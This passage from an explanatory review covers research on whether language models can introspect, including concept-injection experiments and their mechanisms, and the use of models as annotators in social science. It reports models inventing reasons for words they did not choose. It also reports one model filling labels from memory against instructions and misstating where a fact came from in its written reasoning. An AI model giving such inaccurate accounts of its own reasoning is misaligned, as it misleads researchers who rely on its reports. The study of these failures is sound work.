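Here a denotes the activations recorded at one layer, h is the model's normal state at that layer, and α sets the strength of the injection. This is the same operation as steering, but the researchers are interested in the model's reports about itself.

The researchers told the model in the prompt that they could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model tends to talk about an injected concept whether or not it detects the injection, and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model first denied detecting anything,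 then wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported something odd.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A 20% success rate is low, but a model that was only guessing would have raised some false alarms and would rarely have named the right word.

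Other versions of the models did worse. Some variants trained to avoid refusing requests often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, also made this mistake often, and none did better than chance overall.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. The injection might have made the model more likely to say yes to anything, but injecting the same patterns before unrelated questions didn't produce more yes answers. The model might also have claimed a detection only as a way to mention the concept, but Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

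The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt didn't explain injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey warns that vivid details in the successful responses, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", may be made up.

### Criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report:

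| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claude 3.5 Haiku says it carried the 1 |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state, and would change if the state did | A model says it is a transformer because training taught it to say so |
| Internality | The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written | A model reads its own strange replies and infers that something is wrong |
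| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as its own state before describing it | A model starts a sentence with "I am thinking about", and an injected push towards "love" supplies the next word |

Successful injection trials are good evidence for the first three. Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is only indirect. Pushing a model towards the word "bread" could make it output "bread", but that alone wouldn't make it report detecting an injected thought. To report that, the network has to compute something about the state, such as whether it fits the context.

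Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, so a task doesn't count if someone who sees only the input could solve it. The other is second-order computation, so the report must come from a representation of another representation, such as "my normal state was altered". A language model uses its internal states for everything it does, so using them isn't enough to count as introspection. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive reads the label from its activations.

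Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, although the program has no representation of its own processing. A high success rate is therefore not enough to establish that a model represents its own processing. They don't have a direct test for this either, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

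### Self-predictions that need only the input

Some earlier studies had claimed that models can introspect because they could predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues tested whether these tasks required privileged access to the models' internal states.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) drew a dividing line through a model's activations and labelled each sentence by the side it fell on. The model saw labelled examples and then had to label new sentences. In one version, the line separated ethical violations ("I told my baby I hated her when she cried") from acceptable behaviour, so the model could succeed by judging the ethics of the sentence alone. When Singh and colleagues drew a new line from randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer matched any visible property of the sentences, accuracy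 for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

In another version, the line depended on the direction in which the activations varied most. In this version, a simple classifier matched or beat the models' predictions using only the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer.

The other study, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, asked models how strongly they held a belief that the prompt contradicted, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. The models picked the correct one of three labels 42% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and the belief. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% to 57% of the time.

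These results remove the reason to think that the models consulted their internal states, but they don't prove that the models ignored them. The shuffled labels come closer to showing that the models couldn't consult those states, though a line with no visible meaning may also be hard to learn from a prompt with at most 499 examples.

### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

Detecting an injected concept requires privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always both true or both false, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model detected.

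To separate them, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They used five open-weight models because they couldn't retest the Claude models, which aren't accessible outside Anthropic for this kind of experiment.

When the only choices were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much as Claude had, detecting some injections and raising few false alarms on ordinary prompts. But they also labelled manipulated prompts as injections, as did Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 27B mislabelled 48.5% of the manipulated prompts this way and recognised only 10.9% of the real injections. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 32.9% and 35.8%. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, so it didn't reproduce Lindsey's result.

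When models had only two choices, neither described a manipulated prompt well. If a prompt insists that a model is obsessed with sushi, it isn't absurd for the model to answer that someone has put a thought in its mind. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran trials with "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. In those trials, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

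The result for Llama 3.1 70B was less clear under a different wording. The model labelled 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulations, so it didn't reliably identify them. But it labelled only 17.3% of manipulated prompts as injections, so its answers did depend somewhat on which had occurred.

How far this applies to Claude is uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best at layer 2, almost at the input, whereas Opus 4.1 detected them best about two thirds of the way through its layers. A change so close to the input may be harder to distinguish from a change in the text. Singh and colleagues claim that success in Lindsey's design is not enough to establish introspection, and their results support that. They don't conclude that models are incapable of it.

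### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, noticing an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured them separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% of the concepts, while Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

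The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it.

Three further experiments separated noticing from naming:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
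- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
- They counted the words before each guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's response, while correct ones could take around 43.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is wrong, but not what it is. The models name the concept correctly later, as continued steering pushes the text towards it. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which an invented explanation accompanies a real signal. Lindsey also claims little for the naming, writing that it isn't surprising for a steered model to talk about the concept once it has detected an injection.

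Some of the apparent detection probably came from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about themselves. Even at a setting where they responded more strongly to the question about themselves, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the real question, so this tendency doesn't explain all of the apparent detection, but detection rates from open-weight models need controls like these.

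### How models detect an injection

Studies of the mechanism have since partly addressed the sceptics' objections. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, used transcoders to trace detection in Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026).

They found "gate" features in later layers that make the model answer "No" by default. In earlier layers, very many "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances in particular directions. An injection activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates and let the model answer "Yes". Claude 3.5 Haiku's default features for being unable to answer a question work similarly.

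Interventions supported this account. When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Returning the gates to normal had less effect when the researchers made the model guess the concept, reducing its accuracy from 57.7% to 46.2%.

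Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's results, because a model could tell from a suppressed gate that something had happened, but not which concept had caused it.

Detection doesn't seem to be a simple push towards answering "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their patterns in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected the injection in both directions, which couldn't happen if detection depended only on how far the activations moved along a single "yes" direction. Testing detection also helps address causal bypassing, the worry that an intervention produces a state and an accurate report separately. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest existing test against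 bypassing, because the pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

Low detection rates may partly reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first distinguished the two cases after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

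In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of ten words, or at none. The model had to identify the altered word or answer that there was none, rather than answer yes or no. The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so it couldn't use its own text as evidence.

| Model | Named the altered position (chance: 10%) | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
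|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

These rates are averages over six ways of labelling the positions. They are probably higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials.

In each model, a small group of attention heads, called "gates", influenced whether the model reported a position. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it reported. To separate the two roles, the researchers copied the gates' outputs from a run with one altered position and the routers' outputs from a run with a different altered position. The models reported the position from the routers' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gates' run in 3% to 5%.

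In reply to Singh's argument, Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through written text and isn't just a translation of the change into words. When they wrote the concept words into the prompt without altering any activations, the models did poorly at picking out the position. Unusual text therefore wasn't enough to produce the same reports in this task.

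Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "introspection". There is good evidence that some models' reports depend on internal changes that the text doesn't reveal. The evidence for Singh's second condition is much weaker. A circuit in which a disturbance switches off a default "No" is more complex than a program with a threshold, but it could work without representing the disturbance as a change in the model's own state.

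### Information that doesn't reach the report

Locating a change may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and tested whether versions of OLMo 3 32B saved at different stages of training could identify which one. Early in training, a linear probe on the activations identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

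The probe reached 37.2% accuracy even in an untrained network with random weights. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that the architecture carries forward, so a model that learns to report the trace doesn't need broad access to its own computation. Accuracy also depended on which layer the researchers changed. In the fully trained base model, it was 89.6% for changes at layer 0 but 37.7% for equally strong ones at layer 6.

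*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found an even larger gap between what activations contain and what models report. The study took over 78,000 measurements across eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. When asked whether their computation had changed, the models scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Probes detected the same changes in two of the models with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly identified all 100 interventions and all 100 control trials in a test, so the task was possible.

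This null result doesn't hold for all small models, since Zou's were also small and located changes at rates well above chance. The studies' questions differed, and Zou and colleagues had chosen the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, but expressed less confidence when there had been an intervention. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models' final answer was "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection.

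According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026), models don't report information that they have because they don't observe their internal states during training, and so can't learn to describe them accurately. Geiping trained models on questions about ordinary internal events, using questions whose answers can be checked. For example, some models contain many small sub-networks, known as experts, and use only a few for each token. One question might be which of 256 experts in a certain layer ranked highest for the word "cat". The text alone doesn't reveal the answer, but the models learned to answer such questions without losing other capabilities.

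That is closer to normal use than an artificial injection is, but accurate answers after training don't prove that a model reads the state in question. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that trained reports may rely on other signals that correlate with that state.

### Why noticing a concept isn't the same as explaining an answer

A model that detected every injection and named every concept might still be unable to say why it chose an answer. It can presumably detect an injected concept because the concept is anomalous in its context, but the states behind an ordinary answer are not anomalous. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its lookup-table feature for 6 + 9 was working normally, so a mechanism for detecting anomalies would not have flagged it.

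An explanation of an answer must also identify which internal states affected it. A model's correct report of a thought about bread doesn't show whether the thought affected its answer. The thought may have had no effect, like the ignored hints that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes recovered.

A state can also affect a model's behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pattern that represents pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and remained detectable in the activations where the answer forms. Yet the model reported it no more often than in matched control runs, except in one case, where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model could name the state without error.

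A direct test would change the internal cause of an answer and check whether the stated reason changed to match. Cox and colleagues' steering experiments changed the answer, but the model's stated reason, an invented claim about Lionel Messi, did not indicate the real cause.

Another of Lindsey's experiments came closer, because it asked the model about its own output. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 to read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked if it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to say it had meant it if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have this effect.

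So the model's answer drew on its own earlier states, as a faithful post-hoc explanation would need to. But when it accepted the word as its own, it made up a story about why the word had come to mind, although Lindsey had inserted it. The experiment worked best with injections at an earlier layer than the detection task did, which Lindsey takes as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for reporting on themselves rather than one general ability.

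## Language models as measuring instruments in social science

Most social scientists who use a language model want to learn about people or texts rather than the model. They have it label thousands of speeches, posts or survey answers, a task known as annotation, and then analyse the labels. A model could label every speech correctly and still misdescribe how it chose the labels, so whether the labels measure what the researcher wants is a separate question from whether the model's explanations are faithful.

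### From a concept to a variable

Suppose a researcher asks 2,000 people what it is like to live in their area, and wants to know whether people in city centres worry more about safety than people in suburbs. (The survey is invented, but the topic comes from an example in a review by Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), *Validating LLMs in social science*.)

"Safety" could mean crime, traffic or broken pavements, so the researcher chooses a definition and turns it into a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling the answers. The rules might include fear of crime, even when expressed indirectly ("I avoid the park at night"), and exclude complaints about noise or litter. Each prompt contains these rules and one answer. The model replies in text, and software converts the reply into a label, such as 1 for "worried" and 0 for "not worried". The 2,000 labels form a variable that the researcher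 can compare between city centres and suburbs.

Every step affects what the variable measures. In 29 of the 50 measurement tasks that Desai and colleagues examined in published social science, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked for a 1 or 0 on whether a post was offensive, without defining "offensive". Only four tasks used a prompt with detailed rules about what to include and exclude. Human coders can discuss a vague term with each other, but a model interprets it using patterns in its training data, and the researcher can't tell whose understanding of the word that interpretation reflects.

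Desai and colleagues cite Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith's finding that adding detailed definitions to a prompt sometimes made a model's labels worse. Researchers still need a precise definition outside the prompt to judge whether a label is wrong.

Researchers seldom describe how they turn replies into labels; they did so for only six of the 50 tasks. One team discarded posts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the prompt until the model gave a number. In the neighbourhood survey, answers about violent crime might trigger a filter more often than answers about parking. Discarding them would make every area look safer, especially the most dangerous ones.

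The format of the label matters too. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, had models score political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. The scores bunched on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, and different models bunched on different numbers. The researchers got better results by averaging over the probabilities that the model assigned to each number:

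score = Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k), for k from 1 to 9

If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1, the score is the weighted average, 6.5, whereas the most likely single reply is 6. Smaller models did as well or better after fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 pairs of texts that people had compared.

### Construct validity

Social scientists call a concept that they can't observe directly, such as fear or ideology, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. No single test establishes it, so researchers collect several kinds of evidence. Disciplines classify these differently. Desai and colleagues use six kinds:

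| Kind of validity | Question | Check in the neighbourhood survey |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read a few labelled answers and see whether the share of worried residents is believable |
| Convergent | Do they agree with an accepted measurement of the same concept? | Compare them with researchers' own labels for a random sample |
| Discriminant | Do they measure a related concept instead? | Test the model on answers that complain about litter but not about safety |
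| Content | Do they cover the whole concept? | Check that they include indirect signs of fear, such as avoiding the park |
| Predictive | Do they go along with outside facts that they should be related to? | Compare them with whether the street lamps work |
| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory predicts? | See whether residents of close-knit areas worry less |

Desai and colleagues collected 2,143 papers published in leading journals between 2022 and 2025 to find out which checks researchers carry out. In 27 of the papers, researchers prompted a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 measurement tasks. The model annotated data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey participants in the other three.

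The papers reported no validation for eight tasks, five of which produced measurements for a main analysis. For 39 tasks, researchers checked convergent validity, usually by comparing the model's labels with human ones. Other checks were rare. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind, so at least 24 relied on convergent validity alone. Some researchers may have made checks that they didn't report.

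Convergent validity is only as good as the measurement used for comparison. In 16 tasks, researchers compared the model's labels with the output of other software. When that software was an off-the-shelf tool, they mostly hadn't tested whether it worked for their task. One study had human labels for only 50 of its 68,000 posts. If 2% of posts belong to a category, a sample of 50 will contain about one of them, which is too few to estimate how well the model recognises that category.

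In the review, Desai and colleagues count agreement between a model's measurements and its explanations of them as evidence of predictive validity. This seems too generous. Predictive validity requires a fact that doesn't depend on the model, such as the state of the street lamps, but the same model produced both the measurement and the explanation.

Getting the same labels every time isn't evidence that the labels are valid. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) uses 348 written submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, from organisations and people who had also answered survey questions about their concerns. Qwen3.5-397B scored each submission five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainable AI. Agreement between the five sets of scores was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but their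 correlations with the survey answers were only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

The model may have read the submissions correctly. It was asked how much concern the text expressed, while survey respondents were asked how concerned they were. Organisations have reasons to say different things in public than in a survey. Business associations expressed about one point more concern in their submissions than in the survey, on a scale from 0 to 5. The gap was smaller for public authorities and reversed for some other groups. The scores might measure public statements well, but a researcher who used them to measure private attitudes would overestimate how worried business associations are compared with other groups.

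### How well models agree with human coders

Models can label in hours what would take human coders months, and human coders are far from perfect themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the best recent case for model annotation, and it accounts for disagreement among human coders. The study used one labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all PhD students, independently labelled the texts using the same codebooks.

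They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Average agreement (α) | Seven tasks where humans agreed more | Seven tasks where humans agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Between the three humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
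| Between humans and each model, except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with the three humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The researchers also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three humans less than the models did.

Models and people had trouble with the same texts. In the first group of tasks, the models gave the same label as the third human about 89% of the time when the other two humans agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed. A mismatch between a model and a human coder may therefore mean that the text or the codebook is ambiguous, not that the model is wrong. For one task, the researchers wrote a clearer codebook, which raised agreement among the humans from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two small older ones did worse with the longer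 instructions.

Some texts stay ambiguous however good the codebook is, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 250 of 1,000 answers clearly express worry about safety and another 100 could reasonably be coded either way, the share of worried residents is between 25% and 35%. Texts on which several models disagree are good candidates for the ambiguous group, so researchers can use disagreement to decide which texts to read themselves.

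The human standard in this study was fairly low. The three coders had no training or practice on the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that models match attentive people who have the same instructions. The evidence for that narrower claim is good. For many projects, the realistic alternative to a model is a few research assistants with a codebook.

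Agreement rates also don't show which texts an annotator gets wrong. Two annotators could each make 10 mistakes in 100 texts, one at random and the other always on texts about the same group of people. They would have the same accuracy, but the second annotator's mistakes could ruin a comparison between groups.

### When the text doesn't contain the answer

A model may have learned things about a person that the text doesn't mention. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested whether this information affects the labels it assigns. They took the 1,000 most-viewed English Wikipedia articles about people and removed five that weren't about real individuals, leaving 995 public figures. They then wrote short texts about ordinary people and inserted these figures' names.

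Each figure had up to four control names. One shared the figure's first name, one shared the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was an unrelated invented name. All the names for a figure appeared in otherwise identical texts, so any difference in the labels had to come from the name. The prompt told the model to label occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that it couldn't determine them.

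Some texts contradicted what the models had learned in training, for example by giving a famous actor's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised at least 93% of the famous names when asked about them separately, but none of them ever replaced a fact in the text with one from training.

Other texts gave no relevant facts and said, for example, that the person had joined a community choir. Claude and Gemini correctly declined to label occupation, age or country. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for famous names than for invented ones. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut. The table shows the size of the effect for Luna under different instructions, in percentage points:

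| Attribute | Standard prompt | Warning that inaccurate annotators lose their place | Bonus for specific answers | Either safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Age | 14.9 | 23.1 | 27.4 | 0 |
| Country | 6.8 | 16.6 | 14.6 | 0 |

With the standard prompt, Luna gave 359 of these unsupported labels to famous names, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person. They are still invalid, because the variable is what the text says about a person. For example, Luna labelled Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment given the text "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", which doesn't mention that she is a musician. Conversely, "plumber" is the valid label for the plumber in Winnipeg, even though it is false of the actor whose name he shares.

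Ordinary checks would miss this error, because the labels would match an encyclopedia and a human coder who recognised the name might fill in the same fact. Yet the error could easily distort a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspapers state men's occupations more often than women's. If more of the men in the articles are famous, the model will fill in more occupations for men, and the researcher will find a difference even if the newspapers treat both groups alike.

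In the Sheryl Crow example, Luna's written reasoning said that Crow "is identified as an entertainer". This reveals the fact Luna based the label on but misstates where that fact came from. A reader could catch the mistake only by checking the reasoning against the text.

Wang and Song tried two safeguards. One added a sentence reminding the model that the person might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure, and the other replaced every name with a placeholder. Both eliminated the shortcuts for occupation, age and country without reducing accuracy on texts that stated those facts.

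When pronouns in the text indicated a person's gender, the reminder lowered Luna's accuracy in labeling gender from 85.9% to 77.7%, while replacing names raised it to 100%. Replacing names requires software that finds them reliably, and it doesn't work if a study is about particular people. The reminder has a similar limitation, since it would be false for news reports about real politicians.

The test used very short texts and very famous people, and only one of the three models took the shortcut, so the 17-point figure does not estimate how often this happens in real research. The result is still a good reason to include texts with missing information when testing a model, because all three models would have passed a test that used only contradictory facts.

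A model could pass the factual test and still be influenced by famous names. In another experiment, the models read short notes about job applicants' hobbies and rated the applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. Giving an applicant a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, although Gemini had never filled in a remembered occupation.

### How label errors bias an estimate

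In the neighbourhood survey, suppose that 30% of people in both city centres and suburbs are worried about safety, so there is no difference to find. Complaints about noise and litter are more common in city centres, and the model sometimes mistakes them for worries about safety:

| | City centres | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who are worried | 300 | 300 |
| Worried residents the model misses | 10 | 30 |
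| Other residents it labels as worried | 110 | 30 |
| Total it labels as worried | 400 | 300 |

The model mislabels 180 of the 2,000 answers, so it is 91% accurate. But according to its labels, 40% of people in city centres are worried and only 30% in suburbs. The usual 95% confidence interval for this difference would be about 10 ± 4 percentage points, so the researcher would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist. Collecting more answers would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong number.

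If an error is the label minus the truth, then

estimated difference = true difference + (average error in city centres − average error in suburbs)

The average error in city centres is (110 − 10) / 1,000 = 0.10. In suburbs, the 30 missed residents and the 30 false alarms cancel out, so the average error is 0. The bias arises because the average error varies with the explanatory variable, which here is where people live.

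Errors that are equally common in both places can also cause bias, though it is milder. Suppose the model correctly labels 90% of worried residents and 90% of the others in both places, and the true shares of worried residents are 50% and 30%. The labels would then give 50% and 34%, which shrinks the difference from 20 points to 16.

The same problem arises when the label is the explanatory variable in a regression. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives the general formula for the bias and explains why accuracy above 90% doesn't eliminate it. A majority vote among several models can reduce errors, but the remaining errors may still be related to other variables. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) had already shown that estimates need correcting even when labels are 80% to 90% accurate.

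Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels would change researchers' conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from published studies and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, first with human labels and then with labels from 18 models. With labels from the most capable models, the conclusion about whether a statistically significant difference existed, or about its direction, was wrong in about 31% of cases, compared with about half for the smallest models. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

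A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The 31% figure also includes many borderline cases. Error rates approached 70% when the result was close to the usual significance threshold, where changing a few labels can reverse the conclusion. A different team of human coders might also have reversed some of those conclusions.

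### Correcting the estimate with expert labels

Researchers can remove this bias if experts label a random sample of the texts. The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, called design-based supervised learning, replaces each model label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = Ŷ + (R / π) · (Y − Ŷ)

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, Y is the expert's label, R is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for expert labelling. If experts label a random 100 of 10,000 texts, π is 0.01. The simplest version uses the model's label directly as Ŷ. In the full method, Ŷ is a statistical prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and other variables.

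In the neighbourhood survey, suppose experts label a random 100 answers from city centres and 100 from suburbs, so π is 0.1. If an expert agrees with the model, the label stays the same. If the model wrongly labelled someone as worried, the corrected value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. If it missed a worried resident, the value is 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. These values make no sense for individuals, but they give the right average. A typical sample from city centres would contain 11 false alarms and one miss, so the corrected total would be

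400 + 10 × (−11 + 1) = 300

This gives the true share of 30%. In suburbs, three false alarms and three misses would cancel out and leave the total at 300, so the false difference would disappear.

The correction works because R / π averages 1 over repeated samples. For a text with π = 0.1, the difference Y − Ŷ is multiplied by 10 if the text is chosen and by 0 otherwise. On average, Ỹ equals Ŷ + (Y − Ŷ), which is Y. This holds whatever mistakes the model makes, but the researcher must choose the texts for expert labeling at random with known probabilities, rather than use whichever were easiest to find. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free software for this and related corrections, including the dsl package for R and ppi_py for Python.

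The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the corrected difference would have a confidence interval of about ±9 percentage points, wider than the misleading ±4 from the model's labels but narrower than the ±13 from the 200 expert labels alone. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, corrections similarly brought false positives down to the expected rate but increased missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Using only 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives at around 10%.

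Random samples work poorly when the category of interest is rare and the model misses many cases of it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a study in which 13% of job postings belonged to the category of interest and the model missed 55% of them. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate would depend on those few. Because π can differ between texts, researchers can sample more heavily where they expect misses, as long as they record each text's probability of being sampled.

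Experts make mistakes too, but the formula treats their labels as the truth. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) covers the common case where ordinary coders label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. Its method applies the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then using the result to correct the model's. In simulations, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10% to 17% compared with using only the texts the expert had reviewed.

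Egami and Shin offer a method for researchers who have no expert labels. It combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, for example from different models, and infers their error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The method assumes that measured features of the texts, such as length or difficulty, account for any errors the models share. If three models trained on similar data all mislabel complaints about litter as fear of crime, and the measured features don't capture the reason, the method can treat the shared label as correct. Egami and Shin provide tests that can reveal some violations of this assumption but can't prove that it holds.

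Expert labels can correct a model's mistakes only relative to what the experts were asked to label. Chew and Williams define the true label as the one expert review would assign, and note that treating this label as a measure of the concept requires a further assumption. If a theory is about safety in general but the codebook covers only crime, the corrected estimate will still leave out traffic safety. If the experts recognise Sheryl Crow and label her an entertainer, the correction will not remove the model's reliance on memory.

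## What a model's rationale can serve as evidence for

Suppose a resident answers the neighbourhood survey with "The buses are good. I avoid the park at night. My neighbour was mugged in March. The rent has gone up again." A model labels the answer "worried about safety" and adds a rationale: "Avoiding the park at night indicates fear of crime." (The answer and the rationale are both invented.) A researcher could use this rationale in four ways, each of which rests on different assumptions:

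| Use | What the researcher concludes | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the label | The model chose "worried" because of the remark about the park | The remark influenced the label as stated, and the rationale omits no other important cause |
| Finding evidence | The remark about the park is worth checking | The remark is in the answer, and a person applying the codebook agrees that it supports the label |
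| Studying the text | The model often justifies this label by mentioning crime | The rationales are a fair sample of what the model writes under known conditions, and the researcher classifies them reliably |
| Standing in for people | Residents who avoid the park would say that they fear crime | Real residents give similar reasons in similar proportions |

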